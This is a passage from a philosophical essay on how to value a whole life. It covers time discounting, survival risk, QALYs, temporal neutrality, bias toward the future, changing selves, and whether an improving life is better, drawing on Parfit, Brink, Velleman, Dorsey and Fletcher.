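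Halevy tested this assumption on economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and then between the same payments delayed by four weeks. After four weeks they chose again. They also made the same choices with a tenth of the money. The experimenters paid a few students according to their $100 choices and the rest according to their $10 choices. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, more than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a test at a single date would have missed their inconsistency.

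Students who expected to choose again might have repeated their earlier answers to reduce their risk, which would make them look consistent. Halevy therefore ran a version with 59 students who didn't know what the second session would involve, and the results were similar. The rewards were money, which is a harder problem for our purposes. As Halevy notes, a student who is unexpectedly short of cash in week 4 has a good reason to want the money sooner, whatever weight she gives to her later well-being. The experiment shows that people's choices can satisfy some of the three conditions and violate others, but it doesn't measure how people weight momentary utility.

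### Discounting as the chance of surviving

Weights that fall with delay can also come from risk. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of surviving from each step to the next, and death has a utility of 0. She is certain to experience u₁, has a 90% chance of reaching u₂, an 81% chance of reaching u₃, and so on. The expected value of her undiscounted sum is

u₁ + 0.9u₂ + 0.81u₃ + …

This is the discounted sum with γ at 0.9. In general, a constant chance p of surviving each step gives the same weights as a discount factor of p, and the expected number of steps is 1/(1 − p), here 10. Someone who also discounts for time itself, by a factor δ, uses γ = pδ. Her choices alone would not show how much of γ came from each source.

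Constant risk is a simplification, because human death rates rise with age. But even if the risk is constant, a person may not know how high it is. Suppose her daily chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. Her chance of surviving one day is then 0.7, and her chance of surviving two is 0.53, the average of 0.81 and 0.25. If she survives ten days, her chance of surviving an eleventh is about 0.9, because her daily chance of survival is then almost certainly the higher one. The effective daily discount factor therefore rises with delay, as it does under hyperbolic weights.

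Exactly hyperbolic weights result if the risk can take any positive value. Let λ be the constant rate of death, so that the chance of surviving D days is e^(−λD). If the person's beliefs about λ follow the density e^(−λ), which favours low rates over high ones, her overall chance of surviving D days is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λD) e^(−λ) dλ = 1/(1 + D)

The biologist Peter Sozou published this explanation of hyperbolic discounting in 1998. Halevy cites it to show that someone can violate stationarity and still be time consistent.

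The two rewards on days 10 and 12 show why. On day 0, the person's chances of surviving to receive them are 1/11 and 1/13, so she prefers the 15 units. If she is still alive on day 10, she has learned that her risk is probably low. Her chance of surviving two more days is now 11/13, up from 1/3 on day 0. The 15 units are therefore worth about 12.7 to her, and she still waits. She would reverse only if she still used her day 0 estimate of the risk on day 10. Hyperbolic weights that come from an uncertain risk thus don't by themselves explain why people abandon their plans.

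The same averaging occurs when a group discounts. If half its members use a factor of 0.9 and half use 0.5, and each has an equal say, the group's average weights are the same as the survival chances in the example with two possible risks. Each member discounts exponentially, but the group doesn't. According to *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, social preferences that give no single person all the say cannot be stationary, but they can be time consistent if they are not time invariant. The group could stay time consistent by fixing a weight for each calendar date at the outset and keeping to it. If it averages afresh each year, its plans can reverse.

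### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economics applies both summing and discounting to real decisions. To calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), an analyst scores a person's health each year, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and adds up the scores. Ten years at 0.7 come to 7 QALYs. Economic evaluations usually multiply each year's score by a discount weight before adding. Koopmans's conditions apply here too, because Bleichrodt and colleagues' theorem allows each period's outcome to be a state of health instead of an amount of consumption.

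In its 2022 methods manual, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, set a rate of 3.5% a year for both costs and health effects. At that rate, thirty years in full health count as

1 + 1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + … + 1/1.035²⁹ ≈ 19.0

The thirtieth year counts for about 0.37 as much as the first. If discounting starts within the first year, the total is 18.4 QALYs. Even an endless life in full health would count as about 29.6 QALYs, slightly less than thirty undiscounted years.

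The discount rate matters most when the benefits come late. Suppose one programme gives a patient three more years in full health starting now, and another gives ten more years starting 40 years from now. Without discounting, the second programme is better, by 10 QALYs to 3. It is still better at 1.5% a year, by about 5.2 to 3.0, but at 3.5% the first is better, by about 2.9 to 2.2. Prevention often costs money now and improves health decades later, so it tends to do worse as the rate rises.

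A practical advantage of using one rate for costs and health is that delaying an entire programme by a year doesn't change its cost per QALY, because the delay divides its discounted cost and its discounted QALYs by the same number. If costs were discounted at 3.5% and health at 1.5%, each year's delay would lower the cost per QALY by about 2%. An agency that always chose the lowest cost per QALY would then have a reason to postpone the programme every year.

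The analyst also needs to know what the discount rate is meant to account for. Many evaluations already multiply each future year by the patient's chance of being alive in it. Discounting for the risk of death would then count that risk twice, so any further discount needs a different justification.

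## Whether later moments should count for less

If an analyst has already adjusted for the patient's chance of dying, any further discounting treats a year as worth less merely because it comes later. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls this pure time preference and distinguishes it from the ordinary reasons for wanting money early. Money earns interest, an extra dollar matters less to someone who expects to be richer, and the future is uncertain. None of these reasons applies to well-being that is certain to arrive, because nobody can invest well-being and each unit is by definition worth as much as the last.

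Temporal neutrality is the view that the date of a moment makes no difference in itself to how much it counts. It rules out pure time preference but does not determine which formula to use, because the sum and the average are both neutral. Brink (2010) points out in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* that someone can hold that a life is better for having its good parts late and still be neutral, provided that this order really makes the whole life better.

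### The case for equal weight

Sidgwick gave the classic statement of temporal neutrality: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Earlier in the same book, he criticised Bentham for telling people to consider how soon they would enjoy a pleasure when deciding its value. Sidgwick accepted that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if we will have a greater capacity for happiness then, or less if we might not live to see it, but in both cases the difference comes from something other than the date. Brink quotes Frank Ramsey, who called temporal bias "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and John Rawls, who later described neutrality as "a feature of being rational".

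Some neutralists think people who discount are simply misjudging. Plato compared near pleasures to near objects, which look bigger than they are, and the economist Arthur Pigou blamed a defect in our "telescopic faculty". Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubts that this is the whole explanation and describes a way to test it. A volunteer must decide whether to accept a certain pain for the sake of a certain pleasure. He imagines both as vividly as he can before he learns when either would happen, and he knows that a pill will make him forget the decision, so anticipation plays no part. We then tell him either that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away, or the reverse. Parfit thinks the volunteer would probably refuse if the pain came first and might accept if the pleasure came first.

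This is a prediction and not a result, but it describes a coherent attitude. Parfit imagines a man, Proximus, who has it. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly, cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer, and doesn't regret it. Neutralists need to show that he is making a mistake.

Brink's main argument is that later benefits compensate a person for earlier sacrifices. Suppose a woman gives up 3 units of well-being today to gain 5 in ten years. The person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. If she gave up the 3 units so that a stranger could gain 5, nothing would make up for her loss. Nozick used this contrast against utilitarianism, and Brink uses it to explain how someone can be neutral between times without being neutral between people.

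One could object that the woman today and the woman who enjoys the 5 units are different parts of one life, so the woman today is never repaid. Brink replies that a momentary stage of a person doesn't last long enough to be compensated. Longer stretches last, but they overlap, so each moment belongs to indefinitely many of them and it is unclear which one deserves repayment. He thinks the whole person is the natural candidate, just as we notice a rope before its overlapping strands. He adds that taking the separateness of times seriously would most naturally lead to equal concern for each period, which Proximus doesn't have either.

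Proximus can still reply that, although he will be the one who gets the 5 units, 5 units in ten years are not enough to make up for 3 today. Whether a benefit fully compensates for a loss depends on how much each counts, which is what he and the neutralist disagree about. Compensation therefore explains why neutrality between times need not lead to neutrality between people, but it doesn't prove neutrality between times.

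Parfit thinks the best objection to Proximus is the much simpler one that a pain is no less painful for coming later. He adds that people who care only about their own interests can't use this objection, because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. That problem doesn't arise when we judge how good one life is, since every moment in it belongs to the same person. Parfit also says that every plausible theory of self-interest discounts for uncertainty and not for mere remoteness. Proximus admits that the later, greater pain is worse for him but denies that this settles which pain he should prefer, so he is not proposing a rival way to measure lifetime value.

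### Weaker ties to later selves

Parfit's own argument for discounting depends on two psychological relations between stages of a person's life. Two stages are connected to the degree that memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits carry over from one to the other. They are continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. A woman of eighty may have few direct connections to herself at ten but still be continuous with her. Parfit thinks both relations give people reason to care specially about their own futures. Because connectedness usually weakens over time, he concludes that it can be rational to care less about one's more distant future.

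Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit doesn't think we can call the boy irrational, but he thinks we should call the act morally wrong, because people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. On this view, the later suffering still counts as a moral reason against smoking.

Brink objects that the argument gives people too little reason to improve themselves. An addict who gives up drugs, or a neo-Nazi who learns tolerance, may become a very different person. If concern should fall with connectedness, the more a reform would change them, the less prudential reason they have to attempt it. But Brink also argues that connections survive a change of character when the person plays a suitable role in bringing it about. If so, an addict who reforms himself stays well connected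 to his past, and Parfit's view gives him more reason to reform than the objection implies.

Brink's better reply is that a woman's thirties and her eighties are equally parts of her life, however closely each is tied to the present. Parfit anticipated this reply and compared a life to an extended family. All its members are equally relatives, but a cousin has a weaker claim to someone's estate than that person's children do. Brink answers that the estate belongs to one member, whereas a whole life is like property that belongs to the entire family and should be shared equally among its members. The right version of the analogy therefore depends on who is dividing the goods. Brink's version fits when we ask how good the woman's life was, because we are then considering the whole. It is less obvious that she must take the same view when she is deciding what to care about today.

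Ahmed calls Parfit's argument the best justification of discounting, but he doesn't accept it. His objection is that different connections fade at different rates. Suppose that Alice's memories and character traits count equally, and that each day she loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining traits. (As Ahmed says, no real person changes this quickly.) The weight she gives to a moment T days away is then

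0.5 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.5 × 0.8ᵀ

The weight falls by 32% from day 1 to day 2 and by 28% from day 2 to day 3. In the long run it falls by about 20% a day, because nearly all the remaining connections are traits. Each kind of connection decays exponentially but the total doesn't, for the same reason that an uncertain risk of death produces weights that aren't exponential. If Alice applies the same weights to the same delays every day, she can end up reversing her plans.

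Ahmed uses deliberately extreme numbers to show how such reversals could leave someone worse off. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she agrees to give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, with Wednesday close, she values a Thursday unit at only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She wanted to make both trades, but together they leave her with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

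Giving continuity a fixed weight doesn't help, because it then works like an extra connection that never fades. Alice could avoid the loss by becoming steadily more patient as she ages. But Ahmed sees no reason why the length of her past should affect her concern for her future, and Parfit's argument doesn't provide one.

The objection assumes that exploitable preferences are irrational, which Ahmed himself describes only as plausible. Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational and that the best case for exponential weights is deeply flawed. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* replies that Callender's arguments best support a conditional conclusion: if it is rational to favour the near at all, it is rational even when this leads to inconsistent plans. If so, the many social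 scientists who accept discounting only when it is consistent would have to accept inconsistent discounting too, or reject discounting altogether.

### Time preference as a taste

David Hume thought that reason could not condemn a preference like Proximus's. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) quotes him as saying that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". On this view, Proximus needs no more justification for favouring the near future than other people need for preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla.

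But as Podgorski notes, people who prefer chocolate usually do so because they like its taste more, which is a good reason. Proximus, by contrast, often prefers the earlier pleasure despite expecting to enjoy the later one more. Neutralists can therefore accept differences of taste and still argue that a rational person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, such as how far away a pleasure is.

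Podgorski tests this argument on an odder preference. Garfield would rather have a painful operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. Pain feels the same to him on both days, but he strongly wants not to have it on Mondays. Most people would call this irrational. Followers of Hume can criticise preferences only for conflicting with one another or depending on false beliefs. Garfield's preference need not do either, so they cannot criticise it.

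Garfield also counts as rational on two less radical views. One permits any preference that there is no reason against, even if there is no reason for it. The other is the desire theory of well-being, on which having the pain on Tuesday is in one way better for Garfield because that is when he wants it. Podgorski leaves readers to decide whether to accept that Garfield is rational or reject these views.

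Even if Hume is right about preferences, his view doesn't support discounting as a measure of lifetime value. If Proximus's and Garfield's preferences are both beyond criticism, it doesn't follow that early pleasures or painless Mondays add more to the value of a life. Taste affects lifetime value only if the desire theory is right, and then only for people who want their lives to have that shape, as Adler's Fred does.

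### A value that depends on the date

Anyone who uses discount weights to measure how good a life is must also choose the date from which to discount. For example, if two lives have momentary utilities of (10, 2) and (2, 10) over two stages, and γ is 0.5, then the first life is better when evaluated from the start, by 11 to 7. The comparison at the second stage depends on how the weights treat the past.

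| Treatment of the past | From the start: (10, 2) and (2, 10) | From the second stage: (10, 2) and (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting at all | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Past discounted like the future | 11 and 7 | 7 and 11 |
| Past ignored | 11 and 7 | 2 and 10 |
| Exponential weights extended backwards | 11 and 7 | 22 and 14 |

If the person discounts the past as she discounts the future, or ignores the past entirely, the ranking of the two lives reverses even though she has learned nothing new about either. Under both rules, the value of a life depends on the date at which it is assessed.

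Extending the exponential weights backwards preserves the ranking. A moment one step ahead has weight γ, the present has weight 1, and a moment one step back has weight 1/γ, which here is 2. But this makes past moments count for more the further back they are. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a day sixty years ago has nearly eight times the weight of today. Few people who discount because they care most about moments near the present would accept this.

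As with plans, evaluations made at different dates all agree only if the weights change by a constant factor per step, here across the past as well as the future. If that factor is below 1, past moments count for more than the present, and if it is above 1, future moments do. Only a factor of exactly 1, which gives the undiscounted sum, makes the evaluations agree without giving any other time more weight than the present.

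One could accept the backward weights and say that earlier moments matter more, whatever the date. Podgorski discusses Bradley Saad's argument for this view, which assumes that past events remain part of reality while future ones don't yet exist. An earlier pleasure has then existed for longer, which Saad suggests adds to its value. Podgorski replies that a pleasure is better if it lasts longer, but once it is over, the fact that it remains part of the past adds no more pleasure. The reply seems right, and without Saad's argument the weights look arbitrary.

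### Relief that pain is over

Many people treat the past very differently from the future. In Parfit's best-known case, he wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. Surgeons perform this operation without anaesthetic and then give patients a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that he either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today. He hopes that he suffered for ten hours yesterday.

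In a second version, he remembers some of the pain. Either he had five hours of it yesterday and has none to come, or he had two hours yesterday and has one more to come. He again prefers the first, although it means five hours of pain in his life instead of three. Parfit calls this the bias towards the future, and thinks most people would share it and not consider it irrational. If they are right, it is harder to criticise Proximus by saying that mere timing can't matter.

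Parfit argues that people's inability to change the past doesn't explain why they care less about it, since a prisoner who knows he can't escape torture this afternoon is still horrified by it, and is relieved when it is over. Others appeal to the passage of time, which brings future pains closer and takes past ones further away. Parfit is not sure that this does more than restate the difference in how much people care.

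Brink thinks the bias may well be irrational. Before entering hospital, a patient would prefer the one-hour operation, and after leaving she would again prefer to have had the shorter one. She favours the ten-hour operation only when it is behind her and the one-hour operation is still ahead. The bias also seems limited in scope. Someone who can't remember last night's party would gladly commit a small blunder tonight to learn that he had not caused a huge disgrace there. A father who hears that his daughter faces a painful death feels no relief on learning that she has already died in that pain. Brink also suspects that the hospital case is unfair, because the drug removes painful memories but nothing removes painful anticipation. He concedes that the intuition remains strong.

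Tom Dougherty argued in 2011 that the bias can also leave people worse off. Suppose a coin toss has assigned a patient to one of two treatments, but she won't learn which until the end. The early treatment causes four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late one causes two hours on Thursday. She dislikes risk, so she will accept slightly more expected pain to avoid the worst outcome.

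On Monday, a doctor offers the patient a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early treatment and lengthens it by 30 if she is on the late one. She takes the pill because the early treatment is worse overall. On Wednesday, with her memory of Tuesday erased, she cares only about pain to come, so the late treatment now seems worse. She takes a second pill, which adds 30 minutes on the early treatment and removes 29 on the late one. Together, the pills give her an extra minute of pain on either treatment. A neutral patient with the same dislike of risk would refuse the second pill, because she would still count the early treatment's four hours of pain on Tuesday. The patient takes both pills only because she has both the bias and the dislike of risk, so a defender of the bias can blame the dislike of risk, though that seems reasonable enough.

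Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argued in 2015 that future bias conflicts with a wish to avoid regret. Suppose a future-biased woman can have either a superb dinner tonight or a merely good one in a month. If she chooses tonight, then from tomorrow she will have no dinner to look forward to and will wish she had waited. If it is reasonable to avoid foreseeable regrets, it is reasonable for her to choose the worse dinner. She might reply that she should ignore a regret that comes only from looking at the same two dinners from a later date. That reply is sensible, but it treats her later, biased view as a poor guide to what she should choose.

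Experiments suggest that the bias is weaker than Parfit supposed and broader than Brink supposed. Ruth Lee and colleagues reported in 2020 that adults, and children from the age of seven, preferred pain to be in the past and pleasure in the future when the amounts were equal, but typically not when the past held more of the pain or pleasure than the future. Greene and colleagues reported in 2021 that people were biased about their own pains and pleasures, as philosophers had assumed, but were not consistently neutral about other kinds of event or about other people. These were judgements about imagined cases, and someone waiting for an actual operation might feel differently.

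Even if the bias is rational, it doesn't measure how good a life is. Parfit says he would prefer his life to contain more hours of pain if they were all in the past. He also thinks the bias is bad for us. He imagines a man called Timeless, who takes as much pleasure in looking back as in looking forward. Timeless gets no relief when an ordeal ends, but as he grows old he has more to look back on with pleasure, and death troubles him much less.

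### Agents whose values change

So far, each moment's utility has been settled, and the dispute has been about how much weight to give it. A person whose values change may also disagree with her later self about how good an outcome is. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but expects to lose his ideals. So he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks.

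Brink thinks that neutrality can handle such conflicts. If one set of ideals is better than the other, the person has reason to act on the better one, no matter when he holds it. If both are worthwhile, he should look for a course that achieves a substantial part of each, and if there isn't one, he could settle for modest success in both or toss a coin. This advice is reasonable if he can tell which ideals are worthwhile, but the young socialist and the older landowner disagree about that.

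Richard Pettigrew's proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) doesn't require anyone to settle which ideals are better. Each past, present and future self has a utility function that scores whole outcomes. The person deciding now should take a weighted average of these scores and choose the option that does best by it:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here the weights w add up to 1. Each term is one self's evaluation of the entire outcome, including what happens at other times, whereas a momentary utility measures only how good one moment is.

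Suppose the young Russian and his older self score three options as follows.

| | Give all the land | Give half | Keep it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Older self | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Average, young self's weight 0.8 | 8 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Average, young self's weight 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Average, young self's weight 0.2 | 2 | 6.8 | 8 |

With equal weights, he should give away half. But each of the three options is best under some choice of weights, so the proposal gives little guidance until he has chosen the weights.

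He could weight each self by how long it lasts. If he is a socialist for ten years and a landowner for forty, the young self gets 0.2 and he should keep everything, because the long period of complacency outweighs the short period of conviction. He could instead weight each self by how closely it is connected to him now, but then the answer would again depend on when he decides. The young man might give himself 0.8 and sign the land away, while at fifty he would give his landowning self 0.8 and want it back.

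Parfit finds it hard to believe that people should try to fulfil desires they once had and will never have again. But if past desires counted for nothing, a person would be free to drop a project the day she stopped caring about it, whatever she had sacrificed for it.

The weights also mean nothing until the selves' scores share a scale. If each self's utilities form only an interval scale, we can multiply the older self's scores by three without changing any of his preferences. With equal weights, keeping all the land then scores 15, giving half scores 13.5 and giving everything scores 5, which changes the best option. Choosing weights therefore requires comparing how much the outcome matters to a young man and to the man he will become, which is much like comparing two people.

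Finally, as Brink stresses, people's later values depend partly on what they do now. If the young Russian gives the land away and lives among the peasants, he may never become the landowner in the table, and his later self might score that option at 10. Giving everything away would then have the higher average under any weights. But keeping the land would also have the higher average if it made him someone delighted to own it and that later self had enough weight.

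## Whether the order of good and bad moments matters

Someone can give every date the same weight and still think a life is better if it improves over time. The best-known example comes from David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time*. One life begins with a deprived childhood and early setbacks, then rises to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous midlife to a miserable old age. Velleman supposes that every moment of one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, but he thinks most people would still consider the first life better.

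Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example from Temkin with numbers for such lives. Each life has five stages of twenty years. The uphill life has levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the downhill life has the same levels in reverse. Both have a sum of 250 and an average of 50, so anyone who prefers the uphill life must be using some other rule. If the downhill life ended at 12 instead of 10, it would be better on both measures. Discounting also favors the downhill life, which is worth about 222 with γ at 0.9 per stage, while the uphill life is worth about 188.

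Velleman claims that the preference for the uphill life is reasonable, not that it is certainly correct, and that summing momentary utilities would rule it out in advance. But a reasonable judgement can still be mistaken, so the case against summing depends largely on whether anyone can explain why order should matter.

### What atomists hold and holists deny

Raibley divides atomism into three theses. Two of them, described earlier, are the independence of moments from what happens at other times and neutrality about their order. The third is the priority of moments, which says that how well a person is doing at a moment is more basic than how well a longer period, or her whole life, goes. The sum and the average both satisfy neutrality about order. Holists each reject at least one of the three theses, but they disagree about which.

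Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?* (2025), sorts philosophers who think order can matter into two main groups. Velleman, Michael Slote, Joshua Glasgow, Frances Kamm and Fletcher himself reject neutrality about order. They think the order of moments can affect the value of a life without changing the value of each moment. Dorsey and Antti Kauppinen reject the independence of moments. They think events at other times can change how good a moment is, and the adjusted values may still add up to the value of the life. Raibley describes a more radical holism that rejects the priority of moments and starts from the value of the whole life.

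### Misfortunes that later events redeem

Velleman developed his account in response to Slote, who had compared two politicians. One gains power late in life, after years without it, and dies in office at a decent age. The other reaches the same office in his youth, loses it and never regains it. Slote thought the first man was more fortunate and took this to suggest a preference for goods that come late in life.

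Velleman doubts that the date explains the reaction. He imagines asking a politician who knows nothing about his own life whether he would prefer ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the man wouldn't much mind. But the man would care if he learned that the later success would crown a slow climb and the earlier success would come just before a sudden decline.

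An upward trend isn't enough either. Suppose the politician's years of toil end because he wins the lottery and retires. His momentary well-being might rise as much as if he had won an election, but the lottery win makes his struggles unnecessary, whereas an election win would show that they had been worthwhile.

Velleman finds the same contrast in the advice to learn from one's misfortunes. If lifetime value were a sum, someone told to learn from a tragedy could answer that she would rather read a book, since an equally valuable lesson from any source would offset the loss equally well. Nor, he argues, does learning from the tragedy add value by making the tragedy useful. If usefulness were an extra good, we ought to pursue every goal by the most roundabout route, to collect as many useful steps as possible. Velleman concludes that the lesson changes what the tragedy means in the story of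 her life, so that it no longer spoils the life as it did before, even though it was just as bad at the time.

In Velleman's most demanding case, two lives each contain ten years of unhappy marriage followed by lasting contentment. In one, the couple divorces and the person soon remarries happily. In the other, the first marriage matures, and the person comes to regard the bad years as the foundation of later happiness. Velleman stipulates that the two lives are equally good from day to day, but he prefers the second.

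Here even the order of the momentary values is the same. Both lives might have ten years at −3 and then thirty at 6, so any formula that uses only those numbers and their order must rank the lives equally. Dorsey quotes Velleman drawing this conclusion. It may explain why Raibley describes Velleman as rejecting both the priority of moments and neutrality about order, while Fletcher thinks he rejects only neutrality about order.

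One could object that the remarried person once wanted her first marriage to succeed, but it didn't. Velleman replies by supposing that throughout the bad years she also wanted, just as strongly, to start afresh with someone else, but never acted on that desire. Each ending then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which her efforts pay off. This is a good reply to anyone who simply counts fulfilled desires. However, a desire theorist could give extra weight to desires that a person has worked to fulfil, and so reach Velleman's verdict without mentioning stories.

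### Later goods, the prime of life and improvement

Slote also holds that well-being in the prime of life counts for more than well-being in childhood or old age. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, quotes his remark that happy mature years can wipe the slate clean after an unhappy time at school. The corresponding formula is a weighted sum,

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

in which each weight depends on the stage of life.

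This helps the late-blooming politician if his years in power fall within his prime, but it doesn't favour uphill lives in general. Suppose Temkin's first and last stages count for half and the three stages between them count in full. Both lives are then worth 200, because the weights are symmetrical. The uphill life is worth more only if later stages outweigh earlier ones overall. Slote also suggests that a good may be greater because it comes late, but Velleman's question about the thirties and fifties casts doubt on that.

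Glasgow and Kamm give a different explanation: improvement is good in itself and decline is bad in itself. Glasgow holds that a person who drops from a high level to a low one suffers from the loss as well as from being at the low level. Kamm holds that improvement is better than decline even when later events redeem the bad times equally in both. One reason she gives is that decline shows how vulnerable the goods in a life are, whereas if someone ends at her best, only death takes those goods away.

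Dorsey offers four cases against the idea that later goods, or improvements, are always better:

- In the "lost weekend", he enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. In the "found weekend", he is ill on Friday from drinking on Thursday, recovers and enjoys a game on Sunday. The highs and lows match, and he thinks neither weekend is better.
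- Two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that give them bare sensory pleasure. One machine slowly increases the pleasure and the other slowly reduces it. Dorsey can't see how the order could matter.
- Two equally successful people drink a glass of wine every week. One enjoys it a little more each year and the other a little less, with the same total enjoyment. He doubts that this makes the first life better.
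- Jack McKeon had his greatest success as a baseball manager in his seventies, and the American football player John Riggins peaked at 33. Dorsey sees no reason in this to prefer McKeon's life.

Glasgow accepts that the found weekend is better. The weekend and the wine are only a small problem for his view, because such small improvements might add too little value for anyone to notice. The pleasure machines are a harder case, since the change could be as large as we like. Fletcher answers that lives without pain are too unusual to judge reliably. He thinks that if we add pain, it again seems worse to end in it than to begin in it.

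Dorsey thinks an upward slope in well-being is only a sign of something valuable, such as the success of a long-term project. That explains why the slope seems to matter for a politician's career but not for a weekend.

### Adding up gains and losses

We can test the idea that improvement is good in itself by writing it as a formula. Suppose each unit of gain from one moment to the next adds k to the value of a life, and each unit of loss subtracts k. The value of the life is then

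(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) + k[(u₂ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)]

As in the earlier redefinition of momentary value, the terms in between cancel, leaving

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) + k(uₙ − u₁)

With k at 0.5, Temkin's uphill life is worth 250 + 40 = 290 and his downhill life 210. But a life at 10, 70, 50, 30 and 90 is also worth 290, although it declines through the middle. The order of the moments between the first and last makes no difference, because the formula only reduces the weight of the first moment to 1 − k and raises the weight of the last to 1 + k.

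The path does matter if losses count for more than gains. Suppose a unit of gain adds 0.5 but a unit of loss subtracts 1. The life that dips in the middle gains 120 units and loses 40, so it is worth 250 + 60 − 40 = 270, which is less than the steady climb is worth. On this version, every fall and recovery makes a life worse. This fits Raibley's reading of Broome, that it may be better for a life to pass at an even level.

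Glasgow also gives weight to how fast the level changes. If rapid changes count for more than gradual ones, the path matters again, but with odd results. Suppose a change of 6 in one step counts for 36 and a change of 3 in one step counts for 9. Someone who rises by 6 at once and then falls by 3 twice gains 36 and loses 18, although she is back where she began. By repeating this, she could add any amount of value to her life without ever ending up higher. If gradual changes count for more, slow rises and sudden falls have the same effect.

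This difficulty arises for any view on which the path matters through changes from moment to moment. Suppose two paths between the same levels add different amounts of value. If we extend both with the same return to the starting level, the two round trips differ in value, so at least one of them must be good or bad in itself. That is plausible for upheavals that a person would rather avoid, but much less plausible for a gain that comes only from rising quickly and sinking slowly.

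Fletcher notes that Glasgow's full view may be more complex than the simple version, because of what he says about some unusual cases. In particular, Glasgow allows gains and losses to count between moments that are not next to each other, as long as the person is conscious. The simplest way to include them all is to compare every moment with every earlier one. For five stages, the differences add up to

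−4u₁ − 2u₂ + 0u₃ + 2u₄ + 4u₅

In a life of n moments, moment t is multiplied by 2t − n − 1. The table uses 0.1 per unit for these comparisons.

| Rule | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 70, 50, 30, 90 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Neighbouring stages, gains and losses at 0.5 | 290 | 290 | 210 |
| Neighbouring stages, gains at 0.5, losses at 1 | 290 | 270 | 170 |
| Every pair of stages, gains and losses at 0.1 | 290 | 274 | 210 |

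Comparing every pair of stages escapes the objection, because the order of the middle stages now matters. But the result is again a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. This amounts to Slote's suggestion that coming late makes a good greater, and it is open to Velleman's doubt about whether the politician would care.

The weights also depend on the number of moments. If we divide a life into eighty years and keep 0.1 per unit, the first year has a weight of −6.9, so a happy infancy would make the life much worse. To avoid this, the value of each comparison would have to shrink as the number of moments grows.

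### Making a beginning worse

We can give a life an upward slope by improving its end or by making its beginning worse. Fletcher uses this to argue against everyone who values the slope, whether for itself or for the story behind it. Suppose an accident erased your memory of the first half of your life, and the second half has gone very well. An investigator calls with the "good news" that your early life was horrible, so your life has gone uphill. Fletcher doesn't think you had any reason to hope for this.

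In another case, parents expect their child's adult life to go fairly well whatever they do. They move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that the child's life will start slightly worse and then improve. In a third case, a young person leaves parties early and reads less enjoyable books so that their life will get better over time. Fletcher thinks none of these people has any reason to do these things, not even one that other reasons outweigh.

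Glasgow suggests in reply that the value of a slope might always be smaller than the difference in momentary value between its two ends. Fletcher calls this coherent but ad hoc, because even a tiny loss of momentary well-being would then have to outweigh the value of an uphill shape, which makes it tempting to say that shape never mattered.

Under the formula, this criticism seems too strong. When gains and losses count equally, Glasgow's principle is equivalent to k being less than 1. Lowering the first stage by 10 then subtracts 10 from the sum and adds only 10k for the steeper rise, so it always makes the life worse. In other comparisons, the slope can still outweigh a loss of momentary well-being. With k at 0.5, Temkin's uphill life is worth 290 and the downhill life that ends at 12 is worth 213, even though the downhill life has the larger sum.

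A better objection is that the first moment can be very short. If time is continuous, making only the first minute of a life 10 units worse hardly changes the total but adds 10k to the value of the rise, so a wretched first minute would improve almost any life. Glasgow could avoid this by measuring the starting level over a longer stretch, such as the whole of childhood, but he would need a reason for choosing that stretch.

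Even then, the horrible childhood would be good news in one respect. Fletcher finds that implausible too, though he acknowledges that people easily overlook reasons when stronger ones oppose them.

### Extra weight for the end

Fletcher's own proposal, which he calls End of Life, is that a person's level of well-being at the end contributes more to the value of her life than her level at any other point. In its simplest form, the value of a life is

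u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁ + m·uₙ

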